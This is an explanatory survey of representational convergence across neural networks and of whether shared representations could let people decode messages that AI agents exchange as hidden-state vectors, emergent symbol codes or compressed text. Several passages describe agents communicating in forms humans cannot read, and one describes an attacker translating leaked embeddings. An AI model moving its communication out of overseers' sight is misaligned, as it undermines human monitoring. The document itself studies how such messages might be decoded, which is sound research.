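# Representational convergence across neural networks and the decoding of machine messages

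## What does it mean to decode a machine message through shared representations?

A neural network is a program built from layers of simple arithmetic units. Its weights, the numbers that govern those units, are learned from examples rather than set by a programmer. The network turns each input, such as a word, a photograph or a document, into a list of numbers called a representation. Researchers also call it a vector, because a list of numbers can serve as the coordinates of a point or the direction of an arrow. Since the mid-2010s, researchers comparing networks have found that separate models often represent the same inputs with similar distances between them, as Quanta Magazine's *Distinct AI Models Seem To Converge On How They Encode Reality* (2026) recounts. This tendency is called representational convergence.

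Over roughly the same period, AI agents, programs in which a model works on a task over many steps, began to exchange messages that people cannot read directly. If two networks have converged on similar representations of the world, someone who understands one network might be able to use it to decode the other's messages.

### From an input to a vector

A toy network might handle three words and have one inner layer of two units. "Dog" enters as (1, 0, 0), "wolf" as (0, 1, 0) and "jellyfish" as (0, 0, 1). Each inner unit multiplies the three input numbers by its own three weights and adds up the products. If training has given one unit the weights 4, 3, 4 and the other 3, 4, −3, then dog becomes (4, 3), wolf (3, 4) and jellyfish (4, −3). An output unit adds the two inner numbers to score how doglike the word is, giving 7 for dog, 7 for wolf and 1 for jellyfish. Real networks work on the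 same principle, but they stack many such layers, with thousands of units in each and a nonlinear step in between.

A vector taken from an inner layer is a hidden state. The vector that a model puts out for a whole text or image is an embedding, and the space in which a model's vectors lie is its latent space. (Usage varies. Liu (2026), in *Beyond tokens*, a survey of vector messages between language models, keeps "embedding" for the vector a model assigns to each input symbol before any processing.)

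Training the toy network again from different random starting weights could produce run B or run C in this table. All three runs give every word exactly the same score.

| | Run A | Run B | Run C |
|---|---|---|---|
| dog | (4, 3) | (−3, 4) | (4, 6) |
| wolf | (3, 4) | (−4, 3) | (3, 8) |
| jellyfish | (4, −3) | (3, 4) | (4, −6) |
| score for a vector (x, y) | x + y | y − x | x + y/2 |
| cosine similarity, dog and wolf | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.97 |
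| cosine similarity, dog and jellyfish | 0.28 | 0.28 | −0.38 |
| cosine similarity, wolf and jellyfish | 0 | 0 | −0.58 |

Run B is run A with the two units swapped and one sign flipped. *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* (Zhao, Walters and Yu, 2025) catalogs many such changes, which alter a network's weights but not its behavior. The task doesn't favor any one version, so the random start and the order of the training data determine which one a run reaches. The coordinates are therefore partly arbitrary and can't be compared directly between runs. Someone who looked up run B's coordinates for jellyfish, (3, 4), in run A's table would find "wolf".

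The angles fare better. Cosine similarity measures the angle θ between two vectors a and b:

cos θ = (a · b) / (‖a‖ ‖b‖)

The top line multiplies the vectors coordinate by coordinate and adds up the results, and the bottom line multiplies their lengths. For dog and wolf in run A, this gives (4×3 + 3×4) / (5×5) = 0.96. A value of 1 means the vectors point in the same direction, 0 means they are at right angles, and −1 means they point in opposite directions. *Relative representations enable zero-shot latent space communication* (Moschella, Maiorca and colleagues, 2022) builds on the fact that rotating, reflecting or uniformly rescaling a whole space leaves every cosine unchanged. Shifting all the vectors by a fixed amount changes the cosines, but many networks center their vectors, which removes most of this problem.

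Run C stretches one axis and still scores perfectly, but the vectors for dog and jellyfish, which were mildly similar, now point away from each other. Identical behavior therefore does not guarantee identical angles. *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* (Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues, 2025) gives the general form of this result for a family of models that includes GPT-style language models. If two such models assign exactly the same probabilities to every output, and their vectors spread across the whole space, an invertible linear map links their representations. This map may stretch as well as rotate. If the probabilities are only nearly the same, such a map is no longer guaranteed. The proof sketch places clusters of inputs around a circle, each beside the vector for its own label, and then rearranges the clusters and labels together to form a second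 model. As the label vectors grow longer, both models become almost certain of the same answers, so their outputs nearly coincide even though they still differ in which clusters lie near each other.

Logic doesn't guarantee that trained networks will agree in angles, so this has to be tested. Moschella and colleagues tested it in an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image through a narrow layer and then rebuilds it. They trained the same autoencoder several times on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, with a narrow layer of two numbers so that the whole space could be plotted on a page. The layouts were rotated or mirrored relative to one another, with distances roughly preserved. *The Geometry of Meaning in Neural Manifolds* (Maiorca, 2026) shows five trainings of a higher-dimensional version. When Maiorca projected each space onto its own directions of greatest spread,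 the digit clusters formed nearly the same picture every time. Projecting all five onto the directions of one run scrambled the other four. These are easy conditions, however, because the runs shared one design and one dataset, and little besides chance differed between them.

### Pairs, matching and translation

According to Ars Technica's *What happens when you put AI to work deciphering lost languages?* (2026), scholars had an anchor for every ancient language they have deciphered, usually a bilingual text such as the Rosetta Stone, or a known related language. Linear A, the script of Bronze Age Crete, has neither. A bilingual text is a form of paired data. For two networks, paired data means inputs for which both networks' vectors are known; for a code, it means messages whose meanings are known. Unpaired data consists of vectors or messages from each side, with no indication of which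 goes with which.

The toy network shows how one might do without known pairs by matching, which means choosing each vector's partner from a list of known candidates. If we remove the labels from runs A and B, each run has three anonymous vectors. Within each run, one pair of vectors has a cosine of 0.96, another 0.28 and the third 0. The vector that belongs to both the 0.96 and 0.28 pairs must represent the same word in both runs, and this determines the partners of the other two.

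Suppose run B has one more word, with the vector (0, 5), and run A's heap holds no partner for it, so any match would be wrong. The three earlier matches still show that a quarter turn maps run A's space to run B's, and undoing that turn puts the new word at (5, 0) in run A's space. Its cosine there is 0.8 with both dog and jellyfish and 0.6 with wolf, so the word might be "seal". Producing the corresponding vector or sentence in this way is translation. An eavesdropper will usually need translation because they won't have a list that is certain to contain the intercepted message.

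Jha, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings*, pose the problem using a leaked database. An attacker has embeddings from an unknown model, but doesn't have the original documents and can't query that model. The attacker can query a different model and knows roughly what kind of text the documents contain, for instance that they are in English. The task is to convert each leaked vector into the one the second model would have produced for the same document. The texts the attacker embeds with the second model need not include any of the leaked documents, so the mapping has to be inferred from the overall shape of the two sets of vectors.

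To grade a translation, the experimenters embed the hidden documents with the second model, producing vectors the translator never had. They rank these vectors by cosine similarity to the translated one and record the correct document's rank. Among 8,192 documents, guessing would give an average rank of about 4,096. A good rank doesn't mean the message can be read, because turning a vector back into words is a separate problem, called embedding inversion. *All AI Models Might Be The Same* (Morris, 2025) explains that inversion is hard because similar texts have similar embeddings, so a first attempt tends to be close to the original wording but not identical.

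### What the messages are made of

Messages sent as vectors are the most literal case. Agents built on language models normally write to each other in words, so the sender reduces its hidden states to text and the receiver builds new hidden states from that text. A latent message skips the text. In *Enabling Agents to Communicate Entirely in Latent Space* (2025), a small trained adapter rescales the sender's last-layer hidden states, which then go straight into the receiver's input between two markers that show where the message starts and stops. *Hidden Messages Between Diffusion Language Model Agents* (2026) compresses the hidden states before sending them. Other systems pass on the key-value cache, the store of intermediate vectors that a language model keeps for the text it has already processed.

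Hidden states are attractive as messages because they can hold more information than text. Liu puts a single word-piece of text at no more than 15 to 17 bits, compared with a raw capacity of over 40,000 bits for one hidden state of 4,096 numbers. This comparison somewhat overstates the advantage, since a text message can contain many word-pieces and nobody supposes that a hidden state uses all its capacity. The drawback is that people cannot read hidden states without special tools.

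Emergent codes are made of discrete symbols that start out meaning nothing. Researchers train two networks on a game in which a sender sees an image and emits a string of symbols, and a receiver uses the string to pick that image out of a set of candidates. Training reinforces the conventions that lead to correct picks. In *Unsupervised Translation of Emergent Communication*, Levy, Paradise and colleagues (2025) treated such messages as texts in a foreign language. They trained a translation system on the messages and a separate collection of English image captions, without pairing any message with a caption. Someone who intercepts an emergent code has no vectors to measure and must infer any geometry from which symbols occur together, which replace one another, and how often each appears.

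Language models also write to each other in text, which can drift from ordinary English when they are under pressure to be brief. *GlossoGen* (Stengel-Eskin, Sander and colleagues, 2026) gave two language-model agents a fictional alien to treat. One agent saw the symptoms, the other held the instructions, and every character they sent used up time. In some runs the agents could also talk freely between rounds and agree on abbreviations. One pair running on GPT 5.4 came to write "@L12gA" for an instruction to play a soft steady tone at all six sides of the patient for 12 seconds, beginning on the left. A pair running on Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote "T1 lf gnt 12s" for the same procedure. Unlike an emergent code, some of this can be guessed on first sight by an English reader (L for left, g for gentle), though the "@" cannot.

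### The argument and what would test it

The case for reading such messages through shared representations comes down to four premises:

1. Separately trained networks converge on similar arrangements of the same things.
2. That similarity is enough to find a map between two networks without paired data.
3. Messages keep the structure of the representations behind them.
4. Animal signals lack these advantages, so agent codes should be far easier to decode.

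Huh, Cheung and colleagues argue in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2024) that images and text are projections of one underlying reality and that networks are approaching a common statistical model of it. Jha and colleagues make a stronger conjecture about a narrower set of networks. They conjecture that when networks share a training objective and a type of data, a translation between their representations can be learned without paired examples, and they built a system called vec2vec to show it. Morris, who helped build vec2vec, hopes this approach can extend to Linear A and whale speech, but grants that it is not obvious such maps can carry meaning faithfully from one language to another. Convergence is supposed to distinguish agent codes from animal signals, yet the hope of decoding whale speech also relies on it.

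Convergence between networks trained on the same data would be weak support for the first premise, since both might have picked up the same quirks of the dataset. Convergence across different datasets would be stronger support, and convergence across different kinds of data, such as pictures and text, would be stronger still. Each network's coordinates are arbitrary, so researchers have to compare the similarities between items in one network with the similarities between the same items in another. One common score is neighbor overlap, the share of an item's nearest neighbors that two models have in common. Scores that collapse when researchers change the layer, the measure or the test items would be evidence against the premise. Alexei Efros, a computer vision researcher at Berkeley, objected in Quanta Magazine to the test items behind one prominent result, captioned Wikipedia pictures,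 because the text carries much the same information as the images by design. EPFL's *Do AI systems learn the same view of the world?* distinguishes the overall shape of a space from which items are near each other, and two models could have the same neighbors but different overall shapes.

Jha and colleagues set up the natural test for unpaired translation, in which the two models embed different texts and the correct pairs are withheld until the end. A translator that needed known pairs to pick its best training run would fail, because an eavesdropper has none. Failure on unfamiliar subject matter would count against the premise, and so would ambiguity. If the vectors for dog, wolf and jellyfish had all been at equal angles to one another, six different labelings would have fit the geometry equally well, and no amount of computation could have identified the right one.

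The third premise extends the argument from representations to messages, and it could fail even if the first two hold. Two agents with closely aligned hidden states might agree to send "1" for dog, "2" for jellyfish and "3" for wolf. This code would work perfectly, but its numbers would place dog closer to jellyfish than to wolf. The premise would be supported if inputs that are close together in the sender's space regularly produced messages that are also close together, and if this pattern recurred when the agents were retrained from scratch. Codes that work but give similar meanings unrelated signals would count against it, as would codes that differ arbitrarily between training runs. Latent messages seem safer because they are made of hidden states, but in some systems a trained compressor or adapter converts the hidden state into the message, and this conversion may not preserve angles.

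The comparison with animals is the hardest premise to test fairly. Decoding animal signals is also a problem of translation without parallel text, which *A Theory of Unsupervised Translation Motivated by Understanding Animal Communication* (2022) studies. A fair test would apply the same method to an agent code and to an animal's signals, with similar amounts of data and similar knowledge of the context of each signal. Researchers who can inspect agents, copy them and replay every exchange have a large advantage over biologists recording animals, but they would have it even if neural networks did not converge. The premise would lose support if agent codes needed paired examples just as animal signals do, or if the physical world that people share with animals, including food, danger and offspring, proved a better guide to meaning than similarity between networks.

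## Do different neural networks come to represent the world alike?

Much of the recent work on convergence responds to a 2024 paper by Huh and colleagues. They proposed that neural networks trained with different objectives, on different datasets and even on different kinds of data are "converging to a shared statistical model of reality". They called this the platonic representation hypothesis, after Plato's allegory of prisoners in a cave who see only the shadows of real objects. In this analogy, the shadows correspond to data such as photographs and sentences.

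The hypothesis combines several claims, some of which could be true without the others. Separate networks might be similar without becoming more similar as they improve, or they might become more similar without approaching an accurate model of anything. Most of the dispute since 2026 is about whether similarity really rises with capability, and what kind of similarity rises.

### Scoring the similarity of two networks

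Coordinates can't be compared between networks, so Huh and colleagues run the same n items through two networks and build a table for each, showing how similar every item is to every other. Both tables are n by n, whatever the networks' widths.

Their main score, neighbor overlap, uses only part of each table. Write N_A(i) for the k items nearest to item i in model A, and N_B(i) for the k nearest in model B. Then

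neighbor overlap = (1/n) Σᵢ |N_A(i) ∩ N_B(i)| / k

Suppose two toy models place five animals along a line, with one number for each animal, and k is 2.

| | dog | wolf | cat | seal | jellyfish |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| position in model A | 0 | 1 | 3 | 7 | 12 |
| position in model B | 2 | 3 | 0 | 5 | 20 |
| two nearest in A | wolf, cat | dog, cat | wolf, dog | cat, jellyfish | seal, cat |
| two nearest in B | wolf, cat | dog, seal | dog, wolf | wolf, dog | seal, wolf |
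| share in common | 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |

The last row averages 0.6, which is only slightly above chance. Each animal has only four possible neighbors, so two unrelated models would average 0.5.

Centered kernel alignment, or CKA, uses the whole table. Subtract the average vector from every vector in a model, then let K be the table of dot products between items in model A and L the same table for model B. In its most common form, linear CKA,

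CKA = Σᵢⱼ KᵢⱼLᵢⱼ / √(Σᵢⱼ Kᵢⱼ² · Σᵢⱼ Lᵢⱼ²)

CKA is the cosine similarity between the two tables, treated as two long vectors. A score of 1 means the tables are proportional. For the five animals the score is 0.78, mostly because both models put the jellyfish far from everything else. Without the jellyfish it drops to 0.29. CKA is therefore sensitive to a few large differences that appear in both models, while neighbor overlap depends only on which items are near each other. Rotating or uniformly rescaling a model's space changes neither score.

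### What the original experiments found

Huh and colleagues first compared 78 vision models, which varied in design, training objective and dataset, on photographs of places. They grouped the models by how many tasks each could handle in a varied visual benchmark. Models that did well on many tasks had high neighbor overlap with one another, while weak models differed from each other in many ways.

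The more surprising comparison was between vision models and language models. Researchers gave pictures from Wikipedia to vision models and the matching captions to language models, then checked whether pictures represented as similar in a vision model had captions represented as similar in a language model. The better a language model was at predicting text, the more closely its similarities matched those in the vision models. CLIP models, which learn from pictures and captions together, matched the language models more closely than other vision models did, but lost some of this advantage after further training on image classification.

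The highest score was about 0.16 out of 1, which means that an item's ten nearest neighbors in the two models had, on average, between one and two in common. Chance would give about 0.01 with 1,024 pairs. Huh and colleagues left open whether the gap between 0.16 and 1 is noise or a sign of major differences. The case for convergence therefore depends more on the upward trend than on the level reached. Bangachev, Bresler and Polyanskiy (2026) point out in *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* that the trend in the original paper was also limited to neighbor overlap. With CKA it was very weak, even between models trained on the same kind of data.

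### Why networks might converge

Huh and colleagues suggest three pressures toward convergence. The first is task generality. Fewer representations are good enough for a thousand tasks than for ten, so models trained on more tasks have fewer possible representations. The second is capacity. If an objective has a best representation, two small networks may be unable to express it and may arrive at different approximations, while two large networks are more likely to reach it. The third is simplicity bias, the tendency of trained networks to find simple fits to their data, which would stop large networks from using their extra capacity on different, needlessly elaborate solutions.

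These arguments explain why the options might narrow. To say what lies at the end, Huh and colleagues describe an idealized world made up of separate events. A network sees pairs of observations and learns to tell pairs that occurred close together from pairs drawn at random. For the best such network, the dot product of the vectors for observations a and b equals, up to a constant,

log [ P(a, b) / (P(a) P(b)) ]

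where P(a, b) is the probability that the two occur together. If a dog and a leash each appear in 5% of scenes and appear together in 2%, the value is log(0.02/0.0025), or log 8. Now suppose that every event produces exactly one image and exactly one sentence, and that either would be enough to identify the event. Images then co-occur with the same probabilities as the corresponding sentences. A vision network and a language network would end up with the same dot products up to a constant, and so with the same distances.

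This derivation needs the one-to-one assumption, which real data violates. A sentence can't convey everything in a photograph, and no photograph conveys "I believe in the freedom of speech", an example from one of the paper's reviewers. Huh and colleagues accept that two models can't converge fully when their inputs contain different information. In a preliminary test, more detailed captions raised the overlap between language and vision models. Huh and colleagues also mention that some of the similarity may come from researchers' habits of copying each other's designs, buying the same hardware and aiming for humanlike performance.

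Bangachev and colleagues offer a more specific account, which also predicts where convergence should stop. In their model, each item has a small set of attributes (a dog is furry, four-legged and a pet), and each network represents every attribute as a direction in its space. An item's vector is roughly a weighted sum of the directions for its attributes, plus noise. Items that share many attributes therefore end up close together in any good network, but the distances between items can still differ because the weights and directions vary from network to network.

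To compare how models represent the world, researchers trained sparse autoencoders, small networks that break a vector down into a few active features, on many models. These features were usually more similar across models than the original vectors. The researchers also found that language models and text embedding models agree more about common English words than about rare ones. The gap between the models shrinks roughly as one over the square root of a word's frequency, as sampling error normally does. If this pattern also holds for messages, unusual content would be the hardest to decode.

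### Chance, width and the search over layers

Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, asked what these scores look like when the two models' representations are unrelated. If n items are paired at random between the models, each of an item's k neighbors in model A has a k/(n − 1) chance of being among its k neighbors in model B. The expected neighbor-overlap score is therefore k/(n − 1), regardless of the networks' width.

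CKA, by contrast, has a chance level that rises with network width. To compare a network of width d₁ with one of width d₂, it adds up the squares of d₁ × d₂ correlations between coordinates. With a finite number n of items, none of these correlations will be exactly zero, even for unrelated networks. For independent data with the same variance in every direction, the expected sum is d₁d₂/(n − 1), which after normalization leaves a chance level of order d/n for networks of width d. In the image–caption experiment d/n ranged from 0.19 to 8, and bigger language models are usually wider, so CKA could rise with model size even if the representations were not converging.

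Depth adds a second bias. Nobody knows in advance which layer of a vision model should match which layer of a language model, so researchers compare every pair of layers and report the highest score. A 24-layer model and a 32-layer model have 768 pairs, any of which could score high by chance. The maximum of many noisy scores rises with their number, which again favors bigger models.

Gröger and colleagues correct for both biases by shuffling. They randomly reassign the captions among the pictures, recompute the score for every layer pair using the same shuffle, and record the maximum. They repeat this many times and set a threshold c that only about 5% of the shuffled maxima exceed. A raw score s becomes (s − c)/(1 − c), or zero if s is below c. For example, a raw score of 0.5 with a threshold of 0.4 becomes about 0.17.

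They applied this calibration to 204 pairs of vision and language models, using the original 1,024 pictures and captions. The correlation between linear CKA and the language models' capability fell from 0.86 before calibration to 0.45 after it. (The correlation measures how consistently the score rises with capability, not how steeply.) For Procrustes distance, which measures how well one set of vectors can be rotated onto another, the correlation fell from 0.89 to 0.39. For neighbor overlap, it stayed near 0.85.

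A version of CKA that gives weight only to very close pairs showed no similarity after calibration. So the models represented the same items as neighbors, but not at the same distances. Gröger and colleagues therefore proposed a weaker claim, the Aristotelian representation hypothesis, that networks converge on shared local neighborhoods. Networks that matched on all distances would also match on neighborhoods, so this claim refines the platonic hypothesis rather than refuting it.

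### What happens on larger test sets

*Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) pursues doubts about the Wikipedia test that Alexei Efros, a co-author, had raised in Quanta Magazine. In a set of only 1,024 items, an item's nearest neighbor may be only loosely related to it, and two models may give it the same neighbor because the set contains nothing closer.

Researchers kept the same 1,024 items as queries and enlarged the pool that each model searched for neighbors. The overlap between the ten nearest neighbors found by a vision model (DINOv2) and those found by a language model (OpenLLaMA) fell from 0.135 with the original pool to 0.008 with 15 million items. For the single nearest neighbor, it fell from 0.058 to 0.001. In a large pool, the vision model might sensibly match a photograph of a car with another car in the same pose, while the language model, just as sensibly,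 matches its caption with one that names the same make of car.

A fall this large is apparently not inevitable as the pool grows, because pairs of language models and pairs of vision models still had overlaps between 0.35 and 0.62 in the enlarged pools. A score of 0.008 is also far above chance, which is less than one in a million at that size. The similarity between image and text models seems to be coarse. When Koepke and colleagues set k to 1% of the pool's size, the overlap between images and text held steady as the pool grew. But 1% of 15 million is 150,000 items, and a neighborhood that large shows little more than what sort of thing a picture depicts. Gröger and colleagues had used 10 neighbors out of 1,024, which is also about 1%, so their "local" neighborhoods were coarse in this sense too.

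Koepke and colleagues tested whether the captions had left out too much, using ImageNet, a standard collection of labeled photographs, and generated captions of up to 500 words. Longer captions helped only up to somewhere between 100 and 250 words, where image–text pairs reached 83–92% of the CKA that pairs of vision models reach. On a different score, the rank correlation between the two models' full lists of distances, they reached only 51–58% of the level for pairs of vision models. Language models agreed closely with one another on the fine ordering within each category, as did vision models, but the two kinds of model ordered items differently from each other, and adding more description did not seem to change that.

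Koepke and colleagues ran the original test on 55 language models. When they measured capability by reasoning and knowledge benchmarks, recent models' overlap with DINOv2 leveled off, whereas the hypothesis would predict a continued rise. When they used two capability measures closer to plain text prediction, the upward trend partly continued. The vision models stayed fixed, which could itself have limited the overlap, but the leveling off appeared with all four sizes of DINOv2.

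For decoding, the difference between pairs of models is more useful than the collapse. A language model's hidden states are a far better guide to another language model's than to a vision model's, and most of the debate about the platonic hypothesis concerns the harder comparison between language and vision.

### Which items are related, and how far apart they are

Neighbor overlap is local and disregards exact distances, while CKA is global and depends on them, so comparing the two measures changes two things at once. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) separates these differences by using spanning trees to build a global score that disregards exact distances.

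A minimum spanning tree connects all the items with the smallest total edge length. One way to build it is to go through the pairs from closest to farthest, adding an edge whenever it joins two groups that are still separate. For the five animals, model A's tree is dog–wolf, wolf–cat, cat–seal and seal–jellyfish. Model B's is dog–wolf, dog–cat, wolf–seal and seal–jellyfish. The spanning-tree overlap is the number of shared edges divided by n − 1, where n is the number of items. These trees share two of their four edges, so their overlap is 0.5.

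After the same calibration, all 204 model pairs shared more spanning-tree edges than expected by chance. Spanning-tree overlap rose with model size much as neighbor overlap did, and the two scores had a rank correlation of 0.968 across pairs. You et al. conclude that convergence extends beyond local neighborhoods to the global pattern of connections.

They then added distances back in. Each shared neighbor or shared edge got a weight of

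exp( −|log(distance in A / distance in B)| / τ )

after they had put both models' distances on a common scale. The number τ sets how strict the comparison is. If two distances differ by 10%, the weight is 0.91 when τ is 1, 0.39 when τ is 0.1, and almost nothing when τ is 0.01.

| Strictness | Neighbor overlap retained | Spanning-tree overlap retained |
|---|---|---|
| τ = 1 | 85.6% | 83.0% |
| τ = 0.1 | 39.2% | 34.9% |
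| τ = 0.01 | 5.8% | 5.5% |

Some decline is inevitable because a smaller τ penalizes any mismatch more heavily. In the last row, a mismatch of only 3% would remove about 95% of the weight. The numbers are roughly what one would expect if the distances between shared neighbors typically differed by about a tenth. That isn't necessarily a small difference, because in spaces with many dimensions most distances fall within a narrow band. It is more telling that the rise with model size flattened as the comparison became stricter. Larger models were more alike in which items they placed close together, but the distances between those items did not become comparably more alike. You et al. found the same pattern with video and text.

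### Criteria of different strength

By the autumn of 2026, four papers had described what the same models share in four different ways. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) argues that the platonic hypothesis can't be judged true or false until its proponents specify what they are comparing and which differences to ignore. Convergence on a small sample can be nearly trivial if any linear map between two models is allowed, since a flexible enough map fits almost anything. If only rotations are allowed, models with different widths and objectives will generally fail to match.

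Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, turn this complaint into a theory. They arrange the tests by strength, where one test is stronger than another if every pair of models that passes the first must also pass the second. Agreement on all distances is at the top, followed by agreement on distances up to a common scale, which is roughly what CKA measures, and then agreement on the order of all distances from shortest to longest. Identical ordering guarantees both identical neighbor sets and identical spanning trees, but neither of those guarantees the other. Mathematicians call this kind of arrangement a lattice. Two models can pass one test and fail another without contradiction, and Shi and colleagues argue that this happened in the four papers. The evidence for the platonic hypothesis came from neighbor overlap, which is near the bottom of the lattice, although the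 hypothesis is a claim about the top.

Shi and colleagues challenge Gröger and colleagues' calibration. The chance level of CKA varies between layers because it depends on how many directions a layer's vectors effectively use, whereas the chance level of neighbor overlap is the same at every layer. Calibrating the highest score across all layer pairs sets the threshold close to the largest chance level for any pair, which may not be the pair that produced the score. If this threshold grows faster than the score as models get bigger, calibration can erase or even reverse a trend. Shi and colleagues measured the trend as the average rank correlation between CKA and model size within four families of language models.

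| Family of language models | CKA trend before calibration | CKA trend after calibration |
|---|---|---|
| BLOOMZ | 0.89 | −0.02 |
| LLaMA-1 | 0.68 | −0.85 |
| OpenLLaMA | 0.88 | 0.18 |
| Pythia | 0.93 | 0.89 |

When they fixed the layer in advance, at the middle or the end of the network, the calibrated trend kept its sign in all four families. They conclude that global convergence remains an open question, which seems right, but this is far from showing that it happens. LLaMA-1 and OpenLLaMA contribute only three model sizes each, too few for a statistically convincing trend in either direction. The same paper also tested the preprocessing that Huh and colleagues used, which clips extreme values before scaling each vector to unit length. With it, the middle-layer trends in the BLOOMZ family were 0.70 for CKA and 0.84 for neighbor overlap, the supposedly robust score. Without the clipping,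 they were −1.00 and −0.92. A trend that changes sign when researchers skip one preprocessing step is weak evidence for a general law.

Shi and colleagues agree that neighbor overlap falls on larger test sets, but attribute at least part of the fall to a change of scale. As the pool grows, the tenth-nearest neighbor gets closer, so the test measures finer distinctions. They measured the overlap on sets of 256 to 16,384 captioned photographs. Making the set ten times larger cut the overlap between vision and language models to roughly a quarter of its previous value, and the overlap between vision models to about three fifths. Overlap between language models that differed only in their random starting point barely changed. This is nearly the same as Koepke and colleagues' earlier conclusion that models trained on different kinds of data agree at a coarse level but differ in the details. The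 two groups mostly disagree about whether to call that a failure of convergence.

Their objection to the spanning-tree result is stronger. A minimum spanning tree always includes the edge from each item to its nearest neighbor. In the five-animal example, both trees consist entirely of these edges. In the vision–language pairs that Shi and colleagues studied, about 88% of the shared tree edges were nearest-neighbor edges, so the global score mostly duplicated a local one. The number of remaining shared edges exceeded chance in nearly all pairs but showed no clear trend with model size.

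Shi and colleagues tested whether vision models and language models agree on the order of all distances and differ only because one compresses long distances. A decoder could hope to estimate and undo such a distortion. They fitted the best order-preserving curve between the two sets of distances. Beyond a simple rescaling and shift, the curve explained about 0.1% of the mismatch or less. The rest varied irregularly from pair to pair.

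### How much comes from architecture and training

Similarity between trained networks might come from their shared design rather than from training. Usama and Chang (2026), in *Convergence Without Understanding*, ran 800 reasoning problems through 14 language models and through untrained copies with random weights. The untrained models had an average CKA of 0.864 with one another, compared with 0.612 for the trained models. Usama and Chang infer that the shared design of these networks makes them similar from the start, and that training then makes them less alike.

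With only 800 items, width could inflate the CKA scores, but it can't explain why neighbor overlap was also higher for untrained models (0.592) than for trained ones (0.435). Chance would give less than 0.01. A plausible explanation is that even a random network preserves some of the structure of its input, so two problems that share many words tend to get similar vectors in any network of this type. If so, a high similarity score between two models given the same text partly reflects the text itself.

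The comparison depends on the choice of layers, though, because the trained models' similarity varied greatly with depth and reached 0.944 in the middle layers, above the untrained average. It's also unclear how the explanation would carry over to pictures and captions, where the two networks don't receive the same input. The finding does show that raw similarity between language models can't be attributed to a shared understanding of the world without an untrained comparison. Usama and Chang also found that CKA was higher on problems that most models got wrong (0.897) than on those most got right (0.830), although mathematics problems showed the opposite pattern. If models were converging because they were all approaching the truth, we would expect them to agree more on the problems they get right.

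Other comparisons also suggest that architecture matters. In *Architecture-Dependent Causal Transfer of Activation States Across Large Language Models* (2026), three language models that process text from left to right had higher CKA with one another than with FLAN-T5, whose encoder uses the words on both sides. Architecture predicted similarity better than the company that made each model or the data it was trained on. However, neighbor overlap did not separate the three models from FLAN-T5.

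Li, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Platonic Representation Hypothesis on World Models*, studied networks that predict how a simulated scene will change after an action. They attached predictors of the same design to several ready-made image encoders and trained them all on the same task. Predictors attached to transformer encoders, the design behind most current models, grew closer to a reference predictor during training. The predictor attached to ResNet, an older convolutional design, stayed far from it. This supports the idea that a shared task makes networks more alike, and suggests that architecture limits how alike they become. But the ResNet version was also the worst planner in four of the five environments, so its distance from the reference could equally reflect the original observation that weak models differ from all others.

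Whether networks form similar representations can even depend on how they are trained. Shi and colleagues repeatedly trained a linear autoencoder, about the simplest network that learns a representation. Under plain gradient descent, none of 48 pairs of runs matched within tolerance on neighbors, scaled distances or CKA, and more data didn't help. Each run kept a distortion from its random start, like the stretched axis in run C of the three-word network. Weight decay, a standard penalty on large weights, removed the distortion, and runs then matched reliably with 4,096 or more examples.

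Training objectives also affect how alike networks' representations are. Shi and colleagues proved that, in an idealized setting, two contrastive objectives produce the same ordering of distances but not the same distances. Real image networks trained with those objectives agreed less than in the theory, and none of the 64 pairs agreed even on neighbors.

### Neighborhoods and distances as clues for a decoder

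The three-word example relied on exact agreement about angles to match unlabeled vectors and place a new one. Neighborhoods determine positions less precisely. In model A of the five-animal example, the jellyfish could sit anywhere between 7 and 13, a range of six units on a twelve-unit line, without changing any animal's two nearest neighbors. Having more items narrows this range, but real models also disagree about some neighbors.

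To compute neighbor overlap or CKA, researchers must already know which caption belongs to which picture, but a decoder may not have this information. A high score shows that a good matching exists, not that anyone could find it without being told.

The divide that Koepke and colleagues found favors someone intercepting messages between language models, since pairs of language models keep a substantial share of their neighbors even among millions of items. The layer a message comes from may matter as much. Usama and Chang split each model at the first layer where its hidden states can be used to predict whether it will answer correctly. The average CKA between models was 0.875 before that layer and 0.274 after it. Some of the latent-message systems described earlier send hidden states from the last layer, in the part of the network where models are least alike. A decoder relying on shared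 neighborhoods there might recover a message's general topic, but it would need something closer to shared distances to distinguish the message from the many others on that topic.

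## How can one network use another's vectors when some examples are paired?

Similarity scores such as CKA only compare tables of numbers. A more practical test is to feed one network's vectors into another and see whether the second network still performs its task. Raw vectors almost never work, so researchers first use paired examples to fit a map from one space to the other.

### Joining two networks

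Model stitching joins the first layers of one trained network, the sender, to the last layers of another, the receiver. A small connecting layer, usually a linear map, sits between them. The researcher freezes both networks and trains only the connecting layer, most often to make the combined network good at the receiver's task.

Lenc and Vedaldi introduced this method in *Understanding image representations by measuring their equivariance and equivalence* (2014) and called the combined networks "Franken-CNNs". Their receiver was AlexNet, an early image classifier that got 43% of its test images wrong on its own. When they passed it another network's vectors directly, the error rate rose above 99%. A connector after the first layer brought the error rate back to 43%. With a connector after the fifth layer, the error rate was 50% if the sender was trained on the same images as AlexNet and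 65% if it was trained on photographs of places. Early layers seem to hold generic visual information that almost any image network can use, while later layers are more specific to a task.

Bansal, Nakkiran and Barak (2021), in *Revisiting Model Stitching to Compare Neural Representations*, turned this into a measure. Let B≤ℓ be the sender's first ℓ layers, A>ℓ the receiver's layers after ℓ, s the connector and L the error on the receiver's task. Then

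stitching penalty = minₛ L(A>ℓ ∘ s ∘ B≤ℓ) − L(A)

where the symbol ∘ chains the pieces together, starting from the right. The penalty is the extra error from replacing the receiver's own first layers with the sender's, using the best connector available. A penalty of 3% means three more mistakes per hundred images.

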